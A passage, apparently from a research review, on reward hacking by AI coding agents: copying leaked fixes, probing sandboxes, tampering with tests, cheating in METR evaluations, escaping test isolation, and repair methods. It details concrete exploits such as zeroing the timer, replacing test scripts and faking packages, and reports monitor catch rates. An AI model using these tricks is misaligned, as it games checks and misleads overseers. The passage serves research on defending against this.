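An attempt that used an existing solution was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The true advantage may be larger if agents looked for existing code more often on tasks they found difficult.

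The model attempts each task eight times, and the training method scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the other seven from its own. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If seven honest attempts earn a reward of 0 and one copied solution earns 1, the copy scores 1 and each honest attempt scores −1/7. Training then makes the steps of the copied solution more likely and the steps of the honest attempts slightly less likely.

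Difficult tasks are especially prone to gaming. In a preliminary test of 3,096 CodeWorld tasks, a model failed all eight attempts at 83 per cent of them. When legitimate attempts almost never succeed, the first success on a task may well come from a loophole, which is then the only successful behaviour training can reinforce. Gaming can therefore increase without any new loopholes, as in the puzzle games.

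A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Zarov and colleagues, found that learning to game production coding environments can lead a model to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

Other developers describe much the same exploits. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its developers added defences, agents read the project's history at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 per cent and edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 per cent. In a further 2.5 per cent of cases, the grader itself inserted the correct fix, so the agent could earn the reward whatever it had done. *One to More, More to One* (2026) gives no rates, but reports that agents in unrestricted pilot runs looked through later versions and searched public websites for the fix.

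In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), agents still searched the project's history in about 21 per cent of runs after developers had removed the answer from the machine. Those runs succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the average of about 60. The searches probably didn't cause the lower success rate, since agents may search more when they are stuck. Agents looked up a fix from an outside source in about 7 per cent of runs, and 61.7 per cent of those runs succeeded.

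### Attempts when the answer is out of reach

Gui studied such attempts using 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. He removed later versions from the history, blocked the network and stopped the agents from changing files, so each model could only read the code and propose a solution. He ran every model three times on every task and examined the commands it gave and its written reasoning.

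He sorted attempts to find the solution into three levels of severity. The least severe was looking for later versions by ordinary means, such as checking another branch or trying to download the fix. The next was searching Git's internal storage for versions that no longer appear in the normal history. The most severe was searching the rest of the machine for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the program, or probing the limits of the isolated environment.

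This method detects failed attempts, while a test of the final program would show only whether it worked. In one run, a model recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, checked whether the network was really blocked, looked for later versions, and then worked out the solution from the code. Counting only successful exploits would have missed this run, even though the outcome would have been different on a computer with internet access.

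Gui's results are a matrix of models and tasks, without percentages. In 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models made an attempt. In the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, 43 of the 80 combinations of model and task (54 per cent) included at least one attempt. Each combination had three runs, so the share of individual runs with an attempt could be lower. If every run had the same independent chance of an attempt, a 23 per cent chance would be enough to produce the 54 per cent figure.

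MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of those ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one, a task about a faulty build system, where it searched the installed packages. Gui considers that search ordinary engineering. He tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately, and it also searched the packages on that task but made no attempts on the other 19. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so their training probably explains much of the difference.

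Gui also argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer. The record from Zhang and colleagues shows how that could happen, but Gui had no access to the training of the models he tested. Some of the commands may also have been innocent. For example, he puts listing the computer's installed libraries in the most severe category, though a programmer might do that for many reasons.

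He also reports that harder tasks drew attempts from more models. He measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between runs. Two models made attempts on a task to make one setting configurable, where the standard deviation was 0.698, and seven did on a task about debugging information, where it was 1.025. But a task that every model always fails would have no variation, so this measure picks out tasks that models sometimes solve, which may not be the hardest.

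### What the counts can and can't show

These records come from real training and from models in current use, and the developers didn't plant the loopholes. The records are therefore better evidence of what happens in practice than small experiments are, but they are much harder to compare, as their differing units show.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues | Repositories with at least one fix for leaked answers | 60 |
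| Zhang and colleagues | Attempts that used an existing solution, in one early run | 12.33% |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Runs that searched the history after developers removed the answer | 21.11% |
| Gui | Model and task combinations with an attempt in any of three runs | 43 of 80 |

Ranking these sources by their figures would be meaningless because the figures measure different things. The 21 per cent mostly covers searches that couldn't succeed, while the 12 per cent covers solutions that agents found. The sources also differ on what counts as gaming. Gui treats reproducing a fix from memory as honest work because the model already had the knowledge when the run began, whereas Zarov and colleagues treat remembered cricket results as a leak. Thaman's exploit rate, a benchmark measure, uses a third set of rules.

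Like the case reports from games, these counts leave out loopholes that nobody noticed. Xiaomi's developers removed later versions of the code from the history of their coding tasks and isolated the tasks from the network. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a further investigation still found many exploits that they hadn't seen in training and that their existing procedures didn't cover. Zarov and colleagues found the finished code still stored in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. Developers who search more thoroughly will report more loopholes, so a low count may mean that the tasks were carefully designed or that the search wasn't thorough.

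In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise warn against treating earlier reports of models exploiting their tests as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because developers improve the agents and the environments at the same time. If fixes removed half the loopholes in an environment while training doubled the agent's small chance of finding each remaining one, the exploit rate would stay about the same, even though both the agent and the environment had changed. A developer could separate the two effects by running the old agent in the new environment and the new agent in the old one, but none of these sources reports doing so.

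### Scores that depend on how testers treat cheating

Gaming can also make it difficult to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, the research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon. If the horizon is ten hours, the model can finish about half the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may work much faster itself. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

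METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, and it normally counts such attempts as failures. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

A model's measured success rate depends on the rule that counts its cheating attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and succeeds by cheating in three. The table compares its success rate under three such rules with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

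| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, the first rule puts the horizon below 16 hours and the other two put it above. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

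Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. On those tasks, every attempt that METR could otherwise have used must have involved cheating. This fits the pattern of more gaming in longer tasks. However, METR doesn't publish cheating rates by task length, and it notes that the wording of instructions can also affect those rates.

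METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and says 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It believed, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far more capable than its best competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. The models' environment therefore extended well beyond the computer running the test, and further than the test's designers had assumed.

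Developers may find it harder to keep such records as models improve. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that agents are exploiting fewer loopholes or hiding their cheating better.

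## Repair studies: whether loopholes can be closed one by one

Repairing an environment can also test the 2016 claim. If a task has only a few loopholes, developers who fix each one they find should eventually close them all. If loopholes multiply with complexity, closing them should take much longer in an open environment and may never be finished.

Earlier repairs don't show whether loopholes can be closed one by one. After Baker and colleagues walled in the hide-and-seek arena, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls. Thaman's four changes to a benchmark removed 87.7 per cent of the gaming, but they targeted kinds of loophole Thaman already knew about. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes during one training run, but that total doesn't show whether new loopholes were becoming rarer.

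### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect patching to stall. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. They then penalise every prohibited drug, so it looks for a new one that isn't on the list. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch moves the AI's best option to the most similar behaviour that the patch doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, and that similar behaviours may well score highly too.

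A designer who bans one behaviour at a time needs a patch for every loophole that scores higher than the intended behaviour, as in the play-testing example with five exploits, but none for a loophole that scores lower. If several loopholes share a cause, such as a timer that the agent can alter, protecting the timer closes them all.

Arbital's argument depends on three conditions. The agent must be searching for whatever best meets its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a designer forbids the centre square, the agent has no nearly equivalent square to use instead, and anyone can check all the others. Chess is far larger, but its rules define winning completely, so nobody has to keep patching a list of good positions. If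 the argument is right, patching will finish in closed tasks and stall in many open ones.

In the comments on the article, a reader called Paul agreed with much of this but thought sensible researchers wouldn't build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of penalties, because that looked "totally doomed". The reply was that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will search for the maximum of anything in a rich domain. Either way, the argument applies to current practice, because developers already train language models on imperfect rewards and patch the rewards as they go.

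### Loopholes in terminal tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for loopholes in five public benchmarks where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. They told three leading models to look for ways to pass each task's tests without doing the work. After more than 40,000 initial trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed loopholes in 331 of 1,860 tasks, or about 18 per cent.

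Many of these tasks had several loopholes. One required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display software, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected answers. Fixing any one loophole would leave the others open. Bercovich and colleagues consider the exploits in their collection hard to patch because they depend on the individual task rather than the software that runs the tests. Their count measures how many tasks capable models can game when told to, which may be far more than the models would game unprompted.

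### The hacker-fixer loop

An overlapping team, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), tried to automate the repairs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by using language models in three roles. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject that exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in one round or ten rounds have been completed.

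Two additions helped the hacker and fixer find and repair more loopholes. The hacker could read the verifier's code, which an agent in training or testing normally can't do. Fixers working on different tasks could share general repairs through a common store.

The researchers tried the loop on two benchmarks. In KernelBench, the agent writes a program for a graphics processor, and the verifier checks the program's output and measures how much faster the program runs than a reference program. An agent can game the speed measurement by replacing the computer's timer with one that always returns zero, which makes the reported speed-up infinite. Terminal Bench contains varied tasks in programming and system administration, each with its own tests.

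The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers. In some attacks, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of a published exploit as a hint.

| Attempts that passed, before and after repair | KernelBench, one task | Terminal Bench, 77 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro attacking with hints | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro attacking without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
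| Claude Opus 4.7 attacking without hints | 61% → 0% | No figure |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro working honestly | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

Defences built with a weaker model therefore held against stronger ones, completely on KernelBench and partly on Terminal Bench. They worked largely because the hacker could read the verifier's code. In one KernelBench task, the reported speed-up was a ratio, so a hacker raised it to 93,862 times by making the reference program do pointless calculations before each timing. Without the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro never found this trick in 49 attempts. When Zhong and colleagues removed both the code access and the sharing, the loop stopped after two rounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61 per cent of its attacks without hints, the same as before the repairs.

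The zero on KernelBench covers only attacks that reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, so smaller exaggerations could still have passed. The loop also checked its KernelBench repairs against a fixed reference solution instead of having a model attempt the task. That solution didn't use a standard function recommended in the task's instructions, so nobody noticed when the repairs blocked the function, and the loop's final verifier rejected every honest attempt.

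The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, which restored the honest pass rate to 98 per cent without letting any attacks back in. Applied to the verifier from the fifth round, the same relaxation raised the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks from 0 to 61 per cent, because that verifier had been blocking attacks partly by rejecting submissions indiscriminately.

### Why KernelBench was easier to repair

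All 100 KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so the fixers were in effect all repairing the same verifier. The final verifier for the task that the researchers tested contained defences from 13 other tasks and none of its own. But sharing repairs explains little of the gap between the benchmarks, because the gap remained when Zhong and colleagues ran the loop without sharing. On KernelBench, success still fell to 2 per cent with hints and to 0 without them. On Terminal Bench, it fell only from about 52 to 46 per cent with hints and from 42 to 24 per cent without them.

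The KernelBench result is less representative because it comes from a single verifier. Terminal Bench's 17 per cent is an average over 77 tasks, and the loop may have repaired many of them as well as it repaired the KernelBench verifier. After the repairs, about 70 per cent of the tasks withstood all three unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 44 per cent. A researcher who tested only one Terminal Bench task, picked at random, could easily have reported complete success.

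The hints differed too. People had discovered all eight Terminal Bench exploits, all of which tampered with the machine where the tests would later run. The most successful exploit left a background program running that waited for the test script to appear, then replaced it with one line recording a pass. It worked in 87 per cent of attempts before the repairs and 73 per cent afterwards. The KernelBench hints included tricks that models had found, which may be closer to what the loop's hacker would try. The results without hints are easier to compare, and they still favour KernelBench.

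Openness probably explains part of the remaining gap between the two benchmarks. A Terminal Bench agent controls a whole machine, and by default the tests run on that machine with the same permissions. Running the tests on a clean machine would stop many exploits, but if the task is to configure a machine, the tests have to inspect the one the agent used. Another task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the isolated environment, the result looks exactly the same as an ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues consider the loophole impossible to fix in the verifier. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to openness.

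Open tasks are also harder to repair because they have more legitimate solutions. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program, and the fixer blocked an exploit by comparing part of the calculation with a reference. The new test also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different but reasonable method. Across the 77 tasks, the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted fell by 11 percentage points after the repairs.

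Repairs can even make some attacks easier. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code but the fixers shared their work, the hacker's success rate with hints on Terminal Bench rose from 43 to 51 per cent, excluding attempts that solved the task honestly. The researchers suggest that the fixers added code that the exploits could use but left the original weakness in place.

The KernelBench attacks stopped working after the repairs, but this does not contradict the nearest unblocked strategy argument, because the attackers had no chance to look for a way round the repairs. The researchers collected the attacking programs once and scored the same programs against each version of the verifier. An agent in reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps receiving rewards and can adjust when an exploit stops earning reward.

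The loop's own hacker could adjust, and in the main KernelBench run it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. In the version without sharing, it ran out of new exploits after eight rounds. The evidence from KernelBench is therefore mixed on whether patching finishes, even in a fairly narrow task. However, a repair can block more than the latest exploit. For example, running the submission and the reference program in separate processes prevents any exploit that relies on one interfering with the other's memory.

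### Regulations as environments

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a longer series of loopholes and repairs. They built 72 simulated environments from systems of rules. For 32, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that authorities had later made to close loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 set the same cases in invented worlds.

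A language model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote strategies, and reinforcement learning rewarded the strategies that scored well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. When a strategy exploited one, the system added a rule against it. In an environment about air fares, for example, the model learned to recommend "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller books a connecting flight that is cheaper than a direct one and gets off at the connection.

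Over ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Much of this ability predated the training. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model for the same number of strategies all at once, it found 54 per cent. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 61 per cent against 52. The real loopholes are also public, so the model may have read about some of them. A broad strategy can also raise the figure considerably. One air-fare strategy matched nine of the ten known amendments.

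Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real rules. The number of loopholes the model found ranged from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in the rules on air fares, and it kept finding new ones throughout. The highest scores mostly came early, so repairs did reduce the value of the remaining loopholes. Later strategies often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit but changed its form to fit the wording of the new rules, much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the added rules addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its cause.

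However, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, was used for nearly every judgement. It simulated the consequences of each strategy, calculated the score, wrote the new rules and classified whether a strategy matched a known loophole. People checked some of this work, agreeing with 93 of 100 decisions about matches and accepting 90 per cent of the model's interpretations of what a strategy involved.

Those checks support the 61 per cent figure better than the claim about new loopholes. A strategy that matches no known amendment might be a real discovery, a harmless plan or something a court would reject at once, and no panel of lawyers assessed them. Exploits may also have kept appearing partly because of how Gemini wrote the rules, since a careful regulator might have closed several loopholes with one amendment.

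The model stopped finding new strategies much sooner in the environments with planted loopholes than in those based on real regulations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each planted environment having a single planted weakness, whereas real regulations have several that interact. This fits the idea that patching finishes when loopholes are few. But about a third of the distinct strategies in the planted environments matched no planted loophole, while the unmatched share in the real regulations was 13 per cent. If those strategies were genuine exploits, the planted environments had many unintended loopholes. If they weren't, some of the discoveries in the real regulations are doubtful too. The planted environments also had more actions and more detailed dynamics, so the comparison doesn't show that loopholes increase with the size of the simulation.

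### Treating the reward as evidence

Some approaches try to avoid gaming without finding each loophole first. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer expects her robot to cross only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and doesn't mention lava. When the robot later meets lava, a literal reading of the reward gives it no reason to avoid it. But the reward would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt whether she thought lava harmless or disastrous, so it provides no evidence of her view of lava.

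In the mathematical version, the probability that a designer would choose a given proxy is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses this to work out which true rewards are plausible. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the route around takes ten steps.

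| If each lava square is worth | Direct route | Route around |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −20 | −46 | −10 |

A robot that takes the reward literally assumes the middle row and walks through the lava, while one that considers all three rows possible and prepares for the worst goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the second method did much better in tests on small grids. It also helped when two sensors that had always given matching readings in training began to give different ones, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A similar agent in NetHack might have distrusted an Oracle that appeared only during a hallucination.

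The method assumes that the proxy works well in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states this as the assumption that the designer "approximately solves the reward design problem". The boat race violates this assumption because the score led the agent to circle in the same game OpenAI used for training. An agent using the method would conclude that the designers probably wanted it to circle. The cautious robot may also get stuck in an open world, where it constantly meets things its designer never considered.

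Recent work still uses the idea that an agent should doubt its reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists inverse reward design among existing approaches to gaming, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats uncertainty about the reward as a sign that the reward may be wrong. This can help only where the agent is uncertain, and an agent that has received the same reward from a phantom item a thousand times has little reason to doubt that the reward will come again.

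### Limiting optimisation

Another approach is to make the agent pursue its reward less intensely. The intuition, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that finding a loophole takes more optimisation than finding the desired behaviour.

Quantilisation has the agent choose at random among actions with fairly high proxy scores instead of taking the one with the highest. Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one with the highest proxy score is a loophole. An agent that maximises the proxy always takes it. An agent that picks at random from the top 100 takes it 1 per cent of the time. But if 50 of the 1,000 actions are loopholes and all of them score in the top 100, the agent games its reward half the time. The method therefore requires loopholes to be rare among the actions it starts from, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where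 such a set would come from.

The evidence from 2026 on limiting optimisation isn't encouraging. In three of their environments, Liu and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which had almost no effect on the loopholes it found. Making its choices less random reduced the share of known loopholes it rediscovered from 70 to 57 per cent at best. The untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes across the real regulations, so its original behaviour wasn't a safe starting point. Limiting optimisation also fails when the loophole is easier to find than the intended route, as in the small boat-race grid where Çağatan and Zhao's models learned to step back and forth before they had tried a lap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that general limits on optimisation are unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

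*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more positive about training that leaves later outcomes out of the reward for each step. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the agent for passing its own tests, it can learn to write easy ones. Under this method, the reward for writing the tests depends on an overseer's approval of them, not on whether the program later passes. The paper cites a 2025 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which the method prevented such multi-step gaming in language-model agents. The method assumes that the overseer can recognise a good step without seeing how it turns out, and it doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step.

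### Relying on the model's understanding

Designers can ask a language model for the intended result, since these models often interpret instructions correctly. In the experiments with reasoning models, clear instructions reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. This approach assumes that the model identifies loopholes as unintended and that this affects its behaviour.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had discovered. It usually caught those with an obvious legal or ethical problem and missed those that relied on vague procedures or on interactions between institutions. Models often refused a direct request to find and exploit a loophole, but almost never refused when the same search was presented as earning a high score.

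Models also differ in how they respond when told to look for an exploit. In the final attempts that Bercovich and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly 42 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's higher rate could reflect a preference for honest work, or just greater skill at the tasks.

A designer can instead ask a second model to judge whether the agent did what the task intended. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious the records of gamed and honest attempts looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest attempts, it caught 82 per cent of the gamed ones when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44 per cent when it saw only the commands and their results. If 100 of 10,000 attempts were gamed, the model with access to the reasoning would flag 82 of them, along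 with 495 honest attempts. The agents in this test had been told to cheat, so they had little reason to hide it in their reasoning.
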